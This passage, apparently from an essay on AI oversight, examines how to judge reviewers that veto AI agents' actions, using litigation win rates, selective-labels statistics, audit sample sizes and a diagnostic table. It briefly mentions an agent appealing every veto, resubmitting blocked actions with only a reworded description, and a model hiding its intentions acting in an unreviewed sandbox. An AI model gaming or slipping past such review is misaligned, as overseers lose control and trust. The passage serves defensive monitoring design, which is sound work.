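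The prediction that plaintiffs win half of trials has fared worse. Lee and Klerman proved in 2016 that it follows from the model only when both sides have the same amount at stake, and only in the limit where forecasts become perfect. Priest and Klein thought American litigation was close to that limit because they took the settlement rate to be 99%, but later research puts it at about two-thirds. Waldfogel found win rates near one-half where only about a tenth of cases reached trial, and wide deviations where many did. Nearly all studies that test the prediction directly find that it fails. In other models, one side knows more than the other and tends to win more often, and Shavell showed that any win rate is possible in such models.

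Baseball's challenges, which succeed just over half the time, fit the prediction fairly well, but Medicare Advantage appeals do not. Doctors know more about their patients than insurers do, and the insurer hears the first appeal itself, so it can concede much as a defendant settles. If an AI agent appeals every veto because nothing deters it, there is no selection. Its success rate covers all vetoes, but is only as informative as the judgement of whoever hears the appeals.

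Win rates can still be useful for comparisons over time. Siegelman and Donohue expected weaker employment discrimination claims to reach the courts in recessions, when dismissed workers have more reason to sue, and found that plaintiffs won less often in those periods. A jump in the share of appeals that succeed is therefore worth investigating if the appeal body and the people appealing have stayed much the same.

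### What would the blocked action have done?

A veto also removes the evidence that would test it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants bail, so the record can't show which of the jailed defendants would have come back. Lenders have the same problem. Studies cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that testing a lending algorithm only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy for everyone who applies. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) points out that the error may be greatest where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

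The harms a reviewer misses are often easier to see than the harmless actions it blocks. Someone eventually looks for accounts that were wrongly deleted, but nobody notices that a blocked deletion would have been fine. Where proposers can't appeal, an institution that responds only to visible mistakes will make its reviewer stricter after each accident and have little reason to relax the standard.

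D'Amour (2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*) met the problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company could use its records to test an algorithm that was stricter than its loan officers, because it knew whether the borrowers the algorithm would have refused had repaid. It could not test a more lenient algorithm, because applicants the officers had refused had no repayment record.

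The same holds for a log of an agent's actions. The reviewer in the earlier worked example blocks about 120 of 10,000 actions. If a more lenient model would have allowed 50 of those, the log shows only that between 0 and 50 of them were harmful. A model does have an advantage over a human reviewer, because its designers can run it on old cases without the original decision influencing it.

D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show that a randomised trial can measure the difference between two decision systems even though no one observes what the blocked cases would have done. Suppose an institution randomly sends 1,000 vetoed actions to a panel that needs a margin of four votes to override, and another 1,000 to a panel that needs a margin of two. The stricter panel lifts 250 vetoes, and two of those actions do harm. The other lifts 290, and 12 do harm. Because the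 cases were assigned at random, we can conclude that the lower threshold led to about 40 more overrides, of which ten were harmful and 30 sound. The lower threshold is worth adopting only if a missed harm is less than three times as bad as a false block.

The trial provides no information about the vetoes that both panels upheld, and it produces ten extra harms, which is unacceptable if they are permanent. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tries to avoid the experiment by using existing differences between reviewers, since a lenient reviewer approves some cases that a strict one would block. It concludes that the assumptions needed to measure exact error rates this way are too strong. The method also fails if every reviewer is a copy of one model, because they would all block the same cases.

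### How many checks are enough?

An auditor can look for missed harms by checking a random sample of the actions the reviewer allowed. Most such audits find few harms or none, so the auditor needs to know which harm rates a clean result rules out. If the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any rate that makes this chance less than 5%, which means rates above about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

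| Cases checked, no harm found | Highest harm rate still plausible | The same, if checkers notice only half of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% (1 in 200) | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Thirty overrides without an accident are still consistent with harm in nearly one override in ten. Ruling out missed harms in more than one approval in 200 requires auditing about 600 approvals and finding no harm, or about 950 if one proves harmful.

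The last column matters because a finding of no harm means little unless someone looked properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was, how many cases there were and how long they were followed. For example, a team whose accounts were deleted may not notice the loss until its tax return is due.

An audit that finds no harmful approvals is also weak evidence that the reviewer is good if harmful proposals are rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer that approves everything has a 55% chance of passing a 600-case audit. The auditor therefore needs to test the reviewer on planted harmful actions. The sample should also include actions that never went to review. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions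 could act there.

Independent regrading can show how many vetoes were wrong, as an audit does for approvals. If the inspector general's 250 refusals had been a simple random sample, the 13% estimate would have a margin of error of about four points. The graders must not share the reviewer's blind spots or interests. *Quality review of mass adjudication* describes how staff lawyers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals checked a random 5–10% of draft decisions for nearly 15 years. The board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, but researchers flatly rejected that figure in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, the check looks for certain types of error that the board itself defines, so it may miss others.

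A trial run in a sandbox can show what a blocked action would have done. The administrator could copy the shared server, run the deletion on the copy and see which programs stop working. This works well for technical questions, but it can't show whether someone would have wanted a deleted file months later. It also suits deletions better than leaks, because the harm from a leak depends on what the recipient does with the data.

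The remaining check is to follow up every override to see whether it caused harm. Its weakness is that a panel lifts only the vetoes it thinks are mistaken. If the overrides turn out harmless, the threshold may be good, or it may be so high that only the obvious cases get through. In the worked example, an override should be harmful less than 1% of the time, and confirming that takes about 300 overrides with none harmful. With seven denials in every 10,000 Codex actions, reaching 300 would take about 430,000 actions even if users overrode every denial.

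Cases near the threshold are the most informative. In the worked example, a panel of eight can override by 6–2 but not by 5–3. After a 5–3 vote, the odds that the action is sound are only 8 to 1, so the expected share of justified vetoes among those that survive by a single vote is about one in nine. If regraders find that almost none of them are justified, the panel judges better than was assumed in the formula and the threshold is too high. If more than one in 100 of the 6–2 overrides does harm, the threshold is too low.

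### Symptoms and changes

Each of these patterns can have an innocent cause, so the table includes a check to make before changing the rule.

| Pattern | Likely fault | Check first | Change to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many vetoes | The reviewer objects too readily or lacks information | Regrade a random sample of vetoes | Give the reviewer the missing facts or narrow the grounds for a veto |
| Few appeals | Appeals are slow, costly or apparently hopeless | Regrade vetoes that nobody appealed | Make appeals cheaper, and send a random share of vetoes to appeal automatically |
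| Overrides almost never do harm | The override threshold is too high | Regrade vetoes that survived by one vote | Lower the threshold for that kind of action if those vetoes were mostly false blocks |
| Proposers keep resubmitting the same action | Refusals don't explain what would be acceptable, or retrying costs nothing | Compare the versions to see whether the action changed or only its description | Require a reason for each veto and new information for each retry, and limit the number of retries |
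| Exemptions keep growing | False blocks are driving people around the reviewer | Audit a random sample of exempted actions | Reduce the false blocks, then withdraw the broadest exemptions |
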